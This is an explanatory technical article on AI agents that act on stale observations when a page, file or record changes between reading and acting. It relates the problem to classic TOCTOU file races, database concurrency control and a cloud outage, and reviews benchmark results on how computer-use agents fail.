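# Acting on stale observations: AI agents whose environment changes between reading and acting

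## What does it mean to act on a stale observation?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by using tools to do things like open web pages, edit files, query databases and place orders. Most agents run in a loop in which the agent observes its environment (for example, through a screenshot or the text of a file), the model reasons about the observation, and the agent acts. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, takes the observations, runs the tool calls the model writes, and can delay or block an action before it takes effect.

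A stale observation is a reading of the environment that no longer matches its current state. Observations can become stale because reasoning takes time, and while an agent reasons, sellers change prices, colleagues edit files, and other programs update records. An agent that acts on a stale observation may do something that suited the state it saw but is wrong for the state its action affects. The time between the observation and the action taking effect is the check-use gap.

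Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The agent opens the page, reads a price of $500, and spends a few seconds checking the price and date and identifying the "Buy" button. During those seconds, the page updates the price to $700. The agent clicks "Buy", and the user pays $100 more than the limit, even though every step of the agent's reasoning was sound. This case comes from *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, who built it into DynWeb, their benchmark of web pages that change on a schedule.

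### When an action counts as stale

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, the paper that introduces a screen-watching system named NightWatch, put the definition into one inequality. Write v(a, s) for the validity of an action a on a screen s: 1 if the action is right for that screen, 0 if it is wrong. The agent observes a screen o and settles on an action a. By the time the harness dispatches the action, the screen has become s′. The action is stale when

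v(a, o) > v(a, s′)

Because v is either 0 or 1, this holds only when the action was valid on the screen the agent observed and is invalid on the screen where it takes effect. Here are the possibilities for the action "buy the ticket" under a $600 limit.

| Price on the page at observation | Price when the order goes in | v(a, o) | v(a, s′) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $700 | 1 | 0 | Stale action |
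| $500 | $550 | 1 | 1 | The price moved, and buying is still right |
| $700 | $700 | 0 | 0 | An ordinary mistake: the agent should never have chosen to buy |
| $700 | $500 | 0 | 1 | A mistake that a price drop happened to repair |

The observation goes stale in three of these rows, but the action goes stale in only one. The change from $500 to $700 is invalidating because it makes the pending action wrong. The change from $500 to $550 is benign, since the agent's reading is out of date but the pending action is still correct.

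The definition depends heavily on v. The $600 limit is in the user's instruction, not on the screen. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a harness cannot simply read v off the screen when it has to decide, so it must estimate it.

Jiang and colleagues come at the same failure from the side of reference. An action always points at something. A click points at whatever lies under certain coordinates, or at an element with a certain identifier, and a purchase points at a price as well as at a button. They write Bind(a, s) for the binding of an action a in a state s, meaning the concrete element or value that a refers to in that state. With s_c for the state at the time of the check and s_u for the state at the time of use, a vulnerability exists when

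s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The Forbes homepage is a real-world example. It first renders as a normal reading view, but a moment later an ad loads over part of the page. If the agent then clicks the coordinates where it saw the article, it opens the ad instead. On the ticket page, the button stays in place, but the price behind it changes from $500 to $700.

The two definitions sometimes disagree. A price that goes from $500 to $550 changes the binding, so the second condition, read literally, flags a purchase the user would be happy with. In the other direction, a one-time login code can expire while the model is thinking. The digits and the box they go into are the same, but the server rejects the code. Jiang and colleagues treat expiry as one of their three kinds of vulnerability, although their formula fits it badly. It seems best to use validity to decide whether an action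 went wrong, and binding to explain how.

### Other faults with the same result

A user who wanted a $500 ticket and finds a $700 charge cannot tell from the charge what went wrong. The price may have changed after the agent read the page, which would make the purchase a stale action. Or the agent may have misread a 7 as a 5, or read everything correctly and picked the wrong item, such as the flexible fare one line below the cheap one. We can separate these cases by asking what the same action would have done if the page had not changed after the agent observed it. The stale action would have bought the $500 ticket, while the misreading and the wrong pick would still have been errors.

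Relying on outdated training knowledge also differs from acting on a stale observation. A model may have learned from old web pages that tickets like this one cost about $500, and may buy one without checking the current price. That agent made no observation that could go stale, and it could fix the problem by looking once. The agent in the ticket example did look, and needed either to look again or to make its order conditional on the price. Improving how accurately an agent reads the page prevents misreadings but doesn't help when the price changes after a correct reading.

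The usual safeguards on tool calls do not catch stale actions. Before running a call to buy tickets, a harness commonly checks that the quantity is a whole number (a type check), that it lies between 1 and 10 (a range check), and that the call contains every required field and no unknown ones (a schema check). If the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent reads it, an order for one ticket still passes every check, because the call is the same. These checks examine only the call, but whether it is stale depends on whether the environment has changed since the agent read it.

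*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulator of infrastructure work such as restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access rights. The models had to write each proposed action in JSON, a structured text format, under constraints that kept the output well-formed. When the simulator executed the proposals directly, 41.7% of decisions from the models that never declined to act had unsafe effects. This percentage is weak evidence of how often such things happen in practice, because the researchers scripted the hazards, which included stale reads, policy changes and earlier writes whose success the agent could not see, and models from 4 to 31 billion parameters had exactly the same rate. The result does show that a well-formed call can be unsafe, and that checking its format will not reveal the problem.

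### A file name that changes its meaning

Programmers knew this kind of failure long before language models. They call it TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use" (older papers spell it TOCTTOU). A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts as if it were still true. The textbook case involves files on Unix, and the standard analysis is Bishop and Dilger's 1996 paper *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*.

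Some Unix programs run with the full rights of the administrator, called root, even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program has to save data in a file that the user names. It ought to write only where the user could have written without help. So the programmer asks first and opens the file second:

```
if (access(filename, W_OK) == 0)        /* may this user write to it? */
    fd = open(filename, O_WRONLY);      /* open it, with root's rights */
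```

Suppose the file name is /tmp/X, a harmless file in a directory open to everyone. The first line confirms that the user may write to it. Before the second line runs, the user replaces the file with a link of the same name to /etc/passwd, the system's password file. The program then opens /tmp/X and gives the user write access to the password file. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

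Bishop and Dilger require two conditions for an exploitable flaw. The program must contain an interval in which a later step relies on an earlier one (the programming condition), and someone else must be able to invalidate the earlier result during that interval (the environmental condition). If no untrusted user can alter the file's directory, the interval still exists but is harmless. The ticket purchase meets both conditions, because the model's thinking time creates the interval and the seller's server can change the price at any time.

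The trick with /tmp/X works because a path name is an indirect reference, and the operating system looks up the file again each time a program uses the name. A file descriptor, the small number that the system returns when a program opens a file, refers directly to that file, and no other process can make it point elsewhere. One remedy is therefore to obtain a stable handle early and use it for every later operation. But a handle only fixes which file the program uses, and the file's contents can still change. Similarly, an agent with an unbreakable reference to the "Buy" button would press the right button but still pay $700.

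The other remedy is to combine the check and the use into one step. The Linux man-pages' *access(2)* entry warns that checking a user's permission before opening a file "creates a security hole". It describes a safer method, which is to switch temporarily to the user's own identity and call open alone, so that the system checks the permission as part of opening the file. The equivalent for the ticket would be an order to "buy at $600 or less", with the seller's server checking the price as it accepts the order.

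In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Dean and Hu (2004) proved that checking a file many times does not protect a program from an attacker who can swap the file before it is used, if the program can check permissions only through the path name, no call both checks and acquires a file in one atomic step (one that nothing can interrupt), and the attacker can win every race. However many checks the program makes, the attacker swaps in the good file just before each one and the bad file just after. Every check is then made on the good file and every other call acts on the same bad one, so the program never detects an inconsistency. Dean and Hu note that the argument also applies to other cases where a program checks something and then uses it.

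They also proposed a way around their theorem. If the program repeats the check and the opening for k extra rounds and compares the results, the attacker has to win at least 2k + 1 races, which ought to become very unlikely as k grows. Other researchers later found an attack that beat this scheme with very high probability and also beat a stronger randomised version.

The theorem is a problem for web agents because ordinary web pages lack the single step. Jiang and colleagues explain that a browser treats an agent as one more source of clicks and keystrokes, and offers no standard way for an outside program to freeze the page while it decides what to do. Checking the page again just before the click shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it. However, the theorem assumes an opponent who always manages to change the page during that gap, and most price refreshes aren't adversarial. If changes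 arrive at random moments, one is much less likely to fall between the check and the click when the check happens a tenth of a second before the click instead of ten seconds before.

### Locks, version checks and write skew

Databases have the same problem in a more orderly setting, because many programs read and write the same records at once. Database designers group related reads and writes into a transaction, and they have several ways to keep one transaction's writes from invalidating another's reads.

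The oldest is the lock. A program that needs a record reserves it, and everyone else has to wait.

```
lock(ticket);  if ticket.price <= 600 then buy(ticket)
unlock(ticket)          # the seller's price change waits until here
```

While the buyer holds the lock, the price it read can't go stale, but locking burdens other programs. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) points out that keeping track of locks is work even for programs that only read, that two programs can end up waiting for each other forever (a deadlock), and that locking may be necessary only in the worst case. To illustrate the last point, the paper describes a database with n separate records and two programs that each touch one record at random. The two collide about once in every n transactions, so locking is unnecessary for the rest.

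Compare-and-swap avoids the waiting. It is a single atomic instruction that takes an expected value and a new value, and writes the new value only if the current value equals the expected one.

```
seen = seats_left                               # 12
compare_and_swap(seats_left, seen, seen - 1)    # fails if seats_left is no longer 12
```

If someone else buys a seat between the read and the swap, the swap fails and the program has to read again. But the instruction compares only values, so the swap still succeeds if the count went from 12 to 11 and back to 12. Systems that need to detect such changes give each record a version number that only increases, and compare that instead.

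Optimistic concurrency control extends the idea from one value to a whole transaction. Kung and Robinson divide the work into a read phase, a validation phase and a write phase. During the read phase, the transaction reads without restriction and makes its changes on private copies. During validation, the system checks whether any other transaction has written to anything in this one's read set (the objects it has read) since this one began. If so, the transaction starts over; otherwise, its changes become visible to other transactions in the write phase.

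```
read the price and the seats left; prepare the order in a private copy
at commit, publish the order if neither has changed since the read; otherwise restart
```

Two details of the design are important for agents. First, the program does not have to declare its read set, because the system's read procedure adds each object to the set as the program reads it. Second, Kung and Robinson's scheme is literally optimistic, since it is worth using only if conflicts are rare and starting over takes little work. If a transaction keeps failing, the system in effect locks the entire database until that transaction gets through.

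The web has a version of this in the If-Match request header. A server can send a document with a tag that identifies its current version. When a client asks to change the document, it can send the tag back in this header, and the server makes the change only if the tag still matches.

```
GET /orders/81                      returns the order, with the tag "v17"
PUT /orders/81, If-Match: "v17"     fails with status 412 if the order is now at "v18"
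```

A 2014 HTTP standard edited by Fielding describes the If-Match header as a way to prevent "lost updates", in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work. *HTTP Semantics* (2022), by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, replaced that standard and kept the header. After a 412 response, the client has to fetch the document again, redo its change on the new version and submit it with the new tag. Repeating the original request with the original tag fails every time, as http.dev's *If-Match* page points out. Zheng and colleagues group If-Match with compare-and-swap and with the record versions in Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines. A check that lets a write through only if the record has not changed since the client read it is a version guard.

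But a guard on the record a program writes can miss a change in data it only read. The result is called write skew. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) explains it with two doctors, Alice and Bob, and a hospital rule that at least one doctor must be on call.

```
Alice's transaction reads "two on call" and takes Alice off call
Bob's transaction reads "two on call" and takes Bob off call      # nobody is on call
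```

The two transactions would have been harmless if run one after the other, in either order, because the second would have found only one doctor left. When they run concurrently, each reads a state that the other is about to change. They write to different rows, so a check for conflicting writes finds none. Locking everything they read would have prevented the error, and so would optimistic validation, since the second transaction's read set is out of date by the time it commits. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* gives a banking example in which either of a couple's two accounts may go negative as long as their sum does not. Two concurrent withdrawals can break that rule together even if both balances are checked before each one. The same error can occur when two agents buy tickets from a travel budget with $900 left. If each reads that figure, buys a $600 ticket and records it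 on a separate line, the budget is overspent by $300.

Write skew is still a problem, and some engineers knowingly accept it. Under *snapshot isolation*, each transaction reads the database as it was when the transaction started, and the system reports a conflict only when two transactions write to the same thing. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on a current Amazon database, reports that the system offers this level and no stricter one because it leads to far fewer aborted transactions. The designers acknowledge that this allows write skew. They give customers ways to avoid it, such as an instruction that treats a read like a write when checking for conflicts, but programmers have to know which reads need it.

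### An outage with no language model in it

On the night of October 19, 2025, a check that had gone stale took down a good part of Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened. DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. The machines behind that name change all the time, so Amazon automates the directory entries. One component, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another component, the Enactor, pick up the latest plan and apply it to one endpoint after another.

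Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in force. That night one Enactor's plan passed this check, but the Enactor then ran into unusually long delays as it worked down its list. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere. When the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional endpoint, it wrote its old plan over the new one, relying on a check that was no longer true. At about the same time, the second Enactor started deleting plans much older than its own, including the one the slow Enactor had applied. This left the endpoint's directory entry empty, and the automation could not repair it.

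The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., but the resulting problems in other services lasted until the following afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

Each individual write was atomic. The Enactors changed the directory through transactions so that several of them could work at the same time without leaving it inconsistent. But an Enactor checked whether its plan was newer only once, outside the transaction, before starting a long loop through all the endpoints. Like the $500 ticket, the plan was valid for the state at the time of the check but not at the time of the write. The clean-up step seems to have failed in a similar way, deleting a plan because it was old when that plan had just gone back into use.

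### What is different when the program is an agent

*Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the term TOCTOU to language-model agents. An agent reads a state in one step and acts on it in the next, assuming it hasn't changed, but an adversary or an ordinary outside process can change it in between. Bishop and Dilger described the same pattern, but two of the conditions that made the older remedies practical no longer hold.

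One difference is speed. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on multi-agent systems should put concurrency control first, contrasts database transactions that finish in microseconds with model inference that takes seconds to minutes. Whole tasks can run for hours or even days, according to *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In the classic file race, the gap was so short that even Dean and Hu's carefully tuned attack succeeded only 14 times in a million attempts on a 500 MHz FreeBSD machine. An agent's gap is long enough for a page to change several times without an attacker. Long gaps also make the database methods less practical. Locking the ticket while a model runs keeps every other buyer waiting, and a failed validation after an hour's work throws away that work. Kung and Robinson did consider transactions with arbitrarily long read phases. Their system keeps a record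 of only a limited number of recent writes, so a transaction that outlasts this record automatically fails validation. They accepted this because they assumed such transactions would be very rare, but agents routinely run that long.

The other difficulty is knowing what the action depended on. Kung and Robinson's database records each read, and a harness can log an agent's tool calls in much the same way. But agents read far more than they use. They search entire code repositories and list everything on a server, and Lyu and colleagues call the resulting read sets "broad and opaque". The ticket page showed the price, along with other fares, a banner and perhaps a count of people viewing the same seat. A check that the whole page is unchanged would stop the purchase whenever the banner rotates. To check only what matters, the harness would need a record that the decision depended on the price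 and the $600 limit, and the agent rarely declares either. The user typed the limit in a sentence, the model compared the price with it somewhere in its reasoning, and the resulting tool call is an instruction to click "Buy".

According to Lyu and colleagues, a value that an agent has read stays in its context, the running text the model works from, even after the agent has acted. The model keeps treating the value as true until a new reading or a message corrects it. An agent that read a fare of $500 but then paid $700 may well tell its user that it found a ticket for $500.

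## How long is the gap, and where in it does an action go wrong?

Agents that operate a screen typically take between 3 and 15 seconds to act on what they have seen. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work such as managing files, typing terminal commands and browsing. The harness logged when it captured each screenshot and when it sent the resulting click or keystroke to the operating system. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds and a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. With only ten tasks and that much spread, the true average for tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 9 seconds. In 45 trials on one simple checkout page, the same model averaged 4.06 seconds and varied much less.

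A 2026 paper on Android phone agents, also titled *Mind the Gap*, found average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds across five agents and three tasks. Each average covers ten trials, so some individual gaps probably fell outside that range. The gap varied more by agent than by task. AutoGLM averaged 4.18 to 5.18 seconds across the three tasks, while Mobile-Agent-v3 averaged at least 10.96 seconds on each.

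Newer models don't necessarily act sooner. When Su and colleagues ran an agent built on MiMo-V2.6-Flash on OSWorld, an average task took 666 seconds, about 470 of them spent on calls to the model. Their figures imply about 29 steps per task and roughly 16 seconds of model time per step. All these numbers leave out the last part of the check-use gap, such as the time a ticket order takes to reach the seller's server, because the clock stops when the harness sends the action.

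The gap can be much longer for coding agents, because an agent may read a file, keep the text in its context, and not edit the file until many steps later. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their coding-agent logs. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, the median turn, from the user's prompt to the agent's reply, took about 20 seconds, and nine turns in ten took less than a minute and a half, but one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

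A reading can be even older than these times suggest, because the agent may edit a file based on what it read in a much earlier turn. The average session in the dataset has about 13 prompts and 110 tool calls, and the user can change the files between turns. Baumann and colleagues do not report the time from reading a file to editing it, which could be seconds or hours.

### What changes the state

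Often the page changes by itself, as when the ad loads over the Forbes homepage or a notice appears at the top of a form and pushes the "Continue" button down. Some changes run on a timer, like the expiry of a login code. In a colour-matching game that Su and colleagues used as a test, the agent chose the cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, so the click would have landed on orange. Other changes come from outside the application. In an example from *Mind the Gap*, a phone call arrives while an agent is preparing to send a message, and the tap meant for "send" answers the call.

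In a code repository, a formatter may rewrite a file when someone saves it. It tidies the code's layout without changing what the code does, but the exact lines the agent remembers may be gone. Other agents can also change files. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the main agent handed at least one task to a subagent, which may work on the same files.

An agent can also invalidate its own actions. Suppose it sends three edits in one batch, each addressed by line number, and the first inserts ten lines near the top of the file. The other two then land ten lines above their targets. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *One Step, Four Clocks* that a similar problem can occur on a screen. A click may reach the application while the agent is already choosing its next action from a screenshot that doesn't show the click's effect. Harnesses usually pause after each action to let the screen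 settle, but the length of the pause varies. Su and colleagues found pauses from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts.

Finally, the user may change the environment. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* that 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions contain repository changes attributed to the user. They use this figure to motivate SWE-Touch, a benchmark in which a simulated user edits code while the agent is working on it.

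The 59% figure is easy to overinterpret because Tan and colleagues do not define what counts as a change attributed to the user. Baumann and colleagues report that people wrote all the committed code in 25.0% of sessions and shared the writing with the agent in another 33.9%. Together these make up 58.9%, so the 59% figure probably counts sessions in which the user wrote a noticeable part of the committed code. The user may have written it before the agent read anything, after the agent had finished, or in a file the agent never opened. In the sessions where people wrote everything, the agent may have made no edits that a user's change could spoil.

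The 59.0% figure may also be falling. Sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, so the same count would now put the figure below half. The sample is early adopters of one logging tool who work in public repositories, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository. The figure shows that users and agents often work on the same code, but it doesn't measure how often a user changes a file between an agent's reading and its edit. Baumann and colleagues mention that a user and an agent sometimes modify the same file at once, which can confuse the records of who wrote what, but they don't count these cases.

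### How small risks add up over a task

A simple model shows how the length of the gap affects the risk. It is only an illustration, and the rates in it are invented. Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate r, independently of each other and of what the agent does. The chance that none arrives during a gap of length g is exp(−rg), so the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−rg)

With one change a minute and a gap of 6.51 seconds, rg is 6.51/60, or about 0.11, and the chance of a change is about 10% per step. Most changes are likely to be benign. If one in twenty is invalidating, an invalidating change arrives every 20 minutes on average, and the chance that one occurs during a gap is about 0.5%.

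But a long task has many gaps, and over 50 steps they add up to 50 × 6.51 = 325.5 seconds, or nearly five and a half minutes. The chance that at least one invalidating change occurs in that time is 1 − exp(−325.5/1200), or about 24%. The table repeats the calculation for the shortest and longest average gaps on Android.

| Gap | Chance of any change in one step | Chance of at least one invalidating change in 50 steps |
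|---|---|---|
| 4.18 s | 7% | 16% |
| 6.51 s | 10% | 24% |
| 15.43 s | 23% | 47% |

Even infrequent changes can cause trouble when the gap is long. If a file changes once an hour on average and the agent edits it half an hour after reading it, the chance that the file has changed in between is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%.

Real changes are less evenly spread than this. A page changes most just after it loads, which is often when the agent takes its screenshot, so the risk at that moment may be well above the average. The model also leaves out changes the agent causes, and it counts a price that rises and falls back as two changes, even if the price is $500 again when the order arrives. The share of changes that are invalidating also depends on the task. A new price matters to an agent buying a ticket but not to one looking up the baggage allowance.

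Timers don't fit the model. An agent that needs 5.3 seconds to click a notification will always miss one that disappears after 4 seconds and always succeed with one that stays for 8. To explain these cases, we need to know when the change happens relative to the agent's steps.

### Four events and four failures

Chen and Wang break the process down into four events:

- **Environment change (E):** something relevant to the task changes.
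- **Observation (O):** a new observation becomes available to the harness.
- **Decision (D):** the action becomes final, and the harness can no longer alter it.
- **Receipt (A):** the application receives the action.

The check-use gap runs from O to A. The decision splits it into two parts, and the harness can change the action only in the first. Chen and Wang distinguish four failures by when the environment changes. Here they are for the ticket purchase.

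| Failure | What happens | On the ticket page |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Relevant evidence disappears before the agent observes it | A warning that the fare is about to rise appears and vanishes between two screenshots |
| Stale | A newer observation is available before the decision, but the agent still uses the old one | A new screenshot shows $700 while the model is reasoning about $500, and the order goes ahead |
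| Invalidated | The action is right at the decision and wrong at receipt | The price rises after the harness has sent the click |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | The sale ends while the model is thinking |

Their use of "stale" is narrower than Su and colleagues' definition, which also covers invalidated and late actions. A missed change sometimes leads to a stale action and sometimes to no action, since an agent that never saw a notification won't try to click it. The categories also overlap a little. If a sale ends while the click is on its way to the server, the click is both invalidated and late.

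These failures need different remedies. To avoid missing a change, the harness has to keep observing while the model thinks. To prevent a stale decision, the new observation must also be able to alter the action the model is already working on. Once the decision is final, new observations cannot help, so the harness can only deliver the action faster or, where the application allows it, attach a condition such as "at $600 or less". The remedy for a late action is to deliver it sooner.

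The total time from observation to action may not show where the action went wrong, as in two of Chen and Wang's test runs. In both, the agent tried to click a notification that had disappeared by the time the click arrived, 400 milliseconds after the observation. In the first run, the notification disappeared after the agent decided to click, while the click was on its way. In the second, it disappeared before the decision, but the latest available screenshot still showed it. Faster delivery might have made the first click succeed, but the second agent needed a more recent screenshot.

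### The same tasks with the clock stopped and running

To measure how much of the failure comes from the environment changing, Chen and Wang ran the same tasks under three conditions. In *Paused* runs, the task stops while the agent thinks. In *Live* runs, it continues, and the action has to be right when the application receives it. In *Replay* runs, the agent receives the same changing screens on the same schedule as in a Live run, but an action still succeeds if it was right for the first screen. If an agent does worse in Replay than in Paused, seeing the screens change is making it choose worse actions. If it does worse in Live than in Replay, some of its actions are out of date by the time the application receives them.

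The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on three tasks. Each experiment used 100 random variants of the task.

| Task | What changes | Paused | Replay | Live | Action in time in Live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click a disappearing notification | It vanishes after 4 s | 100% | 100% | 0% | No, it took 5.3 s |
| Click a moving balloon | It drifts at 8 pixels per second | 100% | 100% | 0% | Yes |
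| Follow a trading signal | The signal reverses after 2 s | 100% | 100% | 0% | Yes |

The model could evidently do all three tasks, and the changing screens did not confuse it. On the notification task, it picked the right target but was too slow. The other two failures are more surprising because the model met the deadlines. It clicked where the balloon had been, and it placed the order that the old signal called for. Clicking the balloon was still the right action and only the coordinates were out of date, but the reversed signal made the order itself wrong.

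A further experiment separated the age of the observation from the speed of the response. Chen and Wang kept the model call, the time of the decision and the time of receipt the same, and varied only which screenshot supplied the coordinates of the click. With the balloon moving at 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed, and clicks based on the latest screenshot before the decision always hit. Since the response time was identical, it cannot explain why one set of clicks hit and the other missed. (Chen and Wang also compare this kind of update with keeping the original action and with running the model again.)

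Speed still matters. A balloon that drifts at 8 pixels per second moves 40 pixels in five seconds but less than one pixel in a tenth of a second, so a fast enough agent would hit it even with old coordinates. When the opportunity is very short, speed may be the whole problem. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) tested agents on opportunities that lasted only 600 milliseconds. It held the model, the task and the information fixed and varied whether the model had to generate its answer at the moment of decision. When the model had to, acting earlier did not help. Performance recovered when the agent prepared its responses beforehand, as a tree of conditional actions, and had enough time to do so.

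Chen and Wang designed each task around one decisive change and timed it to occur during the agent's response, so the drop from 100% to 0% in their results doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. They also ran the timing tests on an agent only after it had passed the Paused version, which partly explains the high Paused scores. Comparing Paused with Live is still informative because the model and the task are the same in both. Another agent, which used one model to plan and a second to locate targets on the screen, dropped less, from 96% in Replay to 29% in Live.

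Most benchmarks for screen agents would not reveal such a drop. Chen and Wang list seven that use recorded pages, screenshots or videos, where nothing can change while the model thinks. Another nine, including OSWorld, run real applications that keep running during that time, but their harnesses alternate strictly between one observation and one action. Only one of the nine, AgentStudio, can penalize an agent for acting late, through an optional time limit.

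The tasks in these live benchmarks also tend to contain little that changes by itself. Su and colleagues describe OSWorld as largely static and argue that generous waits hide timing failures there. A long pause after each action lets the page finish loading before the next screenshot, so less is left to change while the model reasons. A score from such a benchmark is therefore probably closer to a Paused result than to a Live one. When a stale action does make an agent fail, the score shows only that the task failed, not whether the agent misread the screen or the screen changed after the agent read it correctly.

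## How do computer-use agents fail when the screen changes?

Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on DynWeb, the source of the ticket example. DynWeb consists of nine of their own web pages and five real websites. They kept the tasks short and the instructions explicit so that they could attribute a wrong result to the page change rather than to confusion about the task.

Five of the 14 cases change the layout. In one, the user asks for item A on a shop page that is still loading. The agent sees the item and picks a spot to click, but a late advertisement takes that spot and pushes item A down. In another, a subscription pop-up covers the button that leads to an article. The other three involve carousels that rotate through promotions, including those on the eBay and Amazon home pages.

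In seven cases, the data changes but the layout doesn't. In one, the agent is told to buy a stock only if its price is rising. The price climbs when the page opens and then falls by more than it rose, so an agent that buys after the fall breaks the instruction. Other cases include an auction where the bidding passes the user's limit, an item that sells out, live quotes for Apple shares and Bitcoin, and a Google spreadsheet that several people edit at once.

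The last two cases involve time limits. One is a login with a one-time code. If the code has expired, the server sends the agent back to try again, and an agent that always thinks for longer than a code lasts can repeat this indefinitely. The other is a CAPTCHA with a countdown (a CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to keep bots out).

The table shows how many cases of each kind the agents failed.

| Agents | How they act | Layout (5 cases) | Data (7 cases) | Expiry (2 cases) |
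|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, WebVoyager, Browser-Use | On page elements | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| computer-use-demo, openai-cua-sample-app, Cua, UI-TARS-desktop, Bytebot, Agent-S | At screen coordinates | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Midscene | At screen coordinates | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Failures across all ten agents | | 35 of 50 (70%) | 70 of 70 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Seven agents failed all 14 cases, and the other three failed nine. Jiang and colleagues then ran OpenAI's sample app ten times on each case, counting a case as a failure if any run went wrong. The app again failed all 14, and telling it in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

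### Coordinates and elements

An agent that clicks screen coordinates hits whatever has moved there, as on the Forbes homepage. Other agents name a page element, such as a particular button, and the browser finds it wherever it now is. If the element is gone, the action usually fails with an error, which is much better than clicking the wrong thing because the agent learns that something has changed.

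Agents also differ in what they observe. Some see only a screenshot, while others read the page's structure, which is the browser's own list of the page's elements and text. For layout changes, how an agent specifies its action seems to matter more than what it observes. All three agents that resisted layout changes read the structure, but so does Midscene, which failed all five layout cases. Midscene turns what it has read into a click at specific coordinates, and after that it is as vulnerable to layout changes as an agent that saw only a screenshot.

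Midscene is only one agent, and the ten differ in more than how they click. But Chen and Wang's balloon experiment, which was better controlled, supports the same conclusion. Changing only the screenshot that supplied the coordinates turned every miss there into a hit. Element actions can also fail. Jiang and colleagues note that if a page changes an element's identifier or visibility, the reference may break or point to something else.

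Neither kind of action helps when the data changes or a code expires, because the agent has already found the right button or box. The failure on the ticket page is particularly hard to catch because the page after the click does not show the new price. Many real shops show the total again before taking payment, which would give a careful agent another chance to stop.

### How far the DynWeb results go

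The 140 results, from ten agents on 14 cases, are less informative than they seem because the agents showed only two patterns. Each agent either passed all the layout cases or failed all of them, and every agent failed all the other cases. The 100% failure rate for expiry comes from only two pages. Testing more pages would help much more than testing more agents.

The scheduled changes are a larger limitation. Jiang and colleagues timed the changes on their own pages to fall between the observation and the action, so these results show what happens when a page changes in that gap, not how often it does. Chen and Wang varied how long the notification stayed on screen in their task. Their planner-based agent succeeded 96% of the time at every duration when the screen was paused, but did worse at shorter durations when the screen kept running. An agent that fails a DynWeb case might well pass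 it if the page changed half a minute later.

Two of the real-website cases also use a questionable standard. The agent has to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and it fails if the page shows a newer price by the time it answers. Both prices update every few seconds, so an agent that thinks for ten seconds has little chance of passing. Most people who ask for a share price would accept one that is ten seconds old. These look more like benign changes than failures, though the difference would matter to someone about to trade.

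While testing NightWatch, Su and colleagues measured how often targets change when the changes aren't timed to disrupt the agent. On OSWorld's ordinary desktop tasks, they classed 17.4% of an unmodified agent's steps as stale actions, or roughly five per task at about 29 steps each. The agent still completed 66.3% of the tasks. They inferred staleness from changes on the screen, so some of these actions were probably harmless, and the agent must have recovered from many others. On a set of more dynamic web pages, with NightWatch's last check before each action switched off, the target had changed before 15.9% of the actions aimed at a particular place. Neither figure measures how often stale actions caused harm, but both suggest that the problem also occurs outside pages built to cause it.

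Jiang and colleagues collected their agents in late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. By July 2026, the best agents completed more than 85% of the tasks in a checked version of OSWorld, while people had completed 72% of the tasks in the original. The age of the agents matters less than this improvement might suggest, because a better reading of the first screen can't reveal a price that appears after it. But newer agents would do better on DynWeb if they answered faster, looked again before buying, or acted on elements instead of coordinates. Their scores could therefore be quite different, and it would be worth testing them.

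### Changes that come and go between screenshots

DynWeb's pages show the agent what it needs and then change. Two other benchmarks contain information that may never appear in any of the agent's screenshots, so they mostly test what Chen and Wang call missed changes.

*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduced DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks in ten families. In one task, the agent has to count how many of five customer reviews contain the word "excellent", but a carousel shows the reviews in turn, so no single screenshot shows more than one. Other tasks involve podcasts, meetings, phone calls, live dashboards, notifications that disappear, documents that someone else is editing, and games. A program checks the final state of the page in 93 of the tasks, and a language model helps judge the rest.

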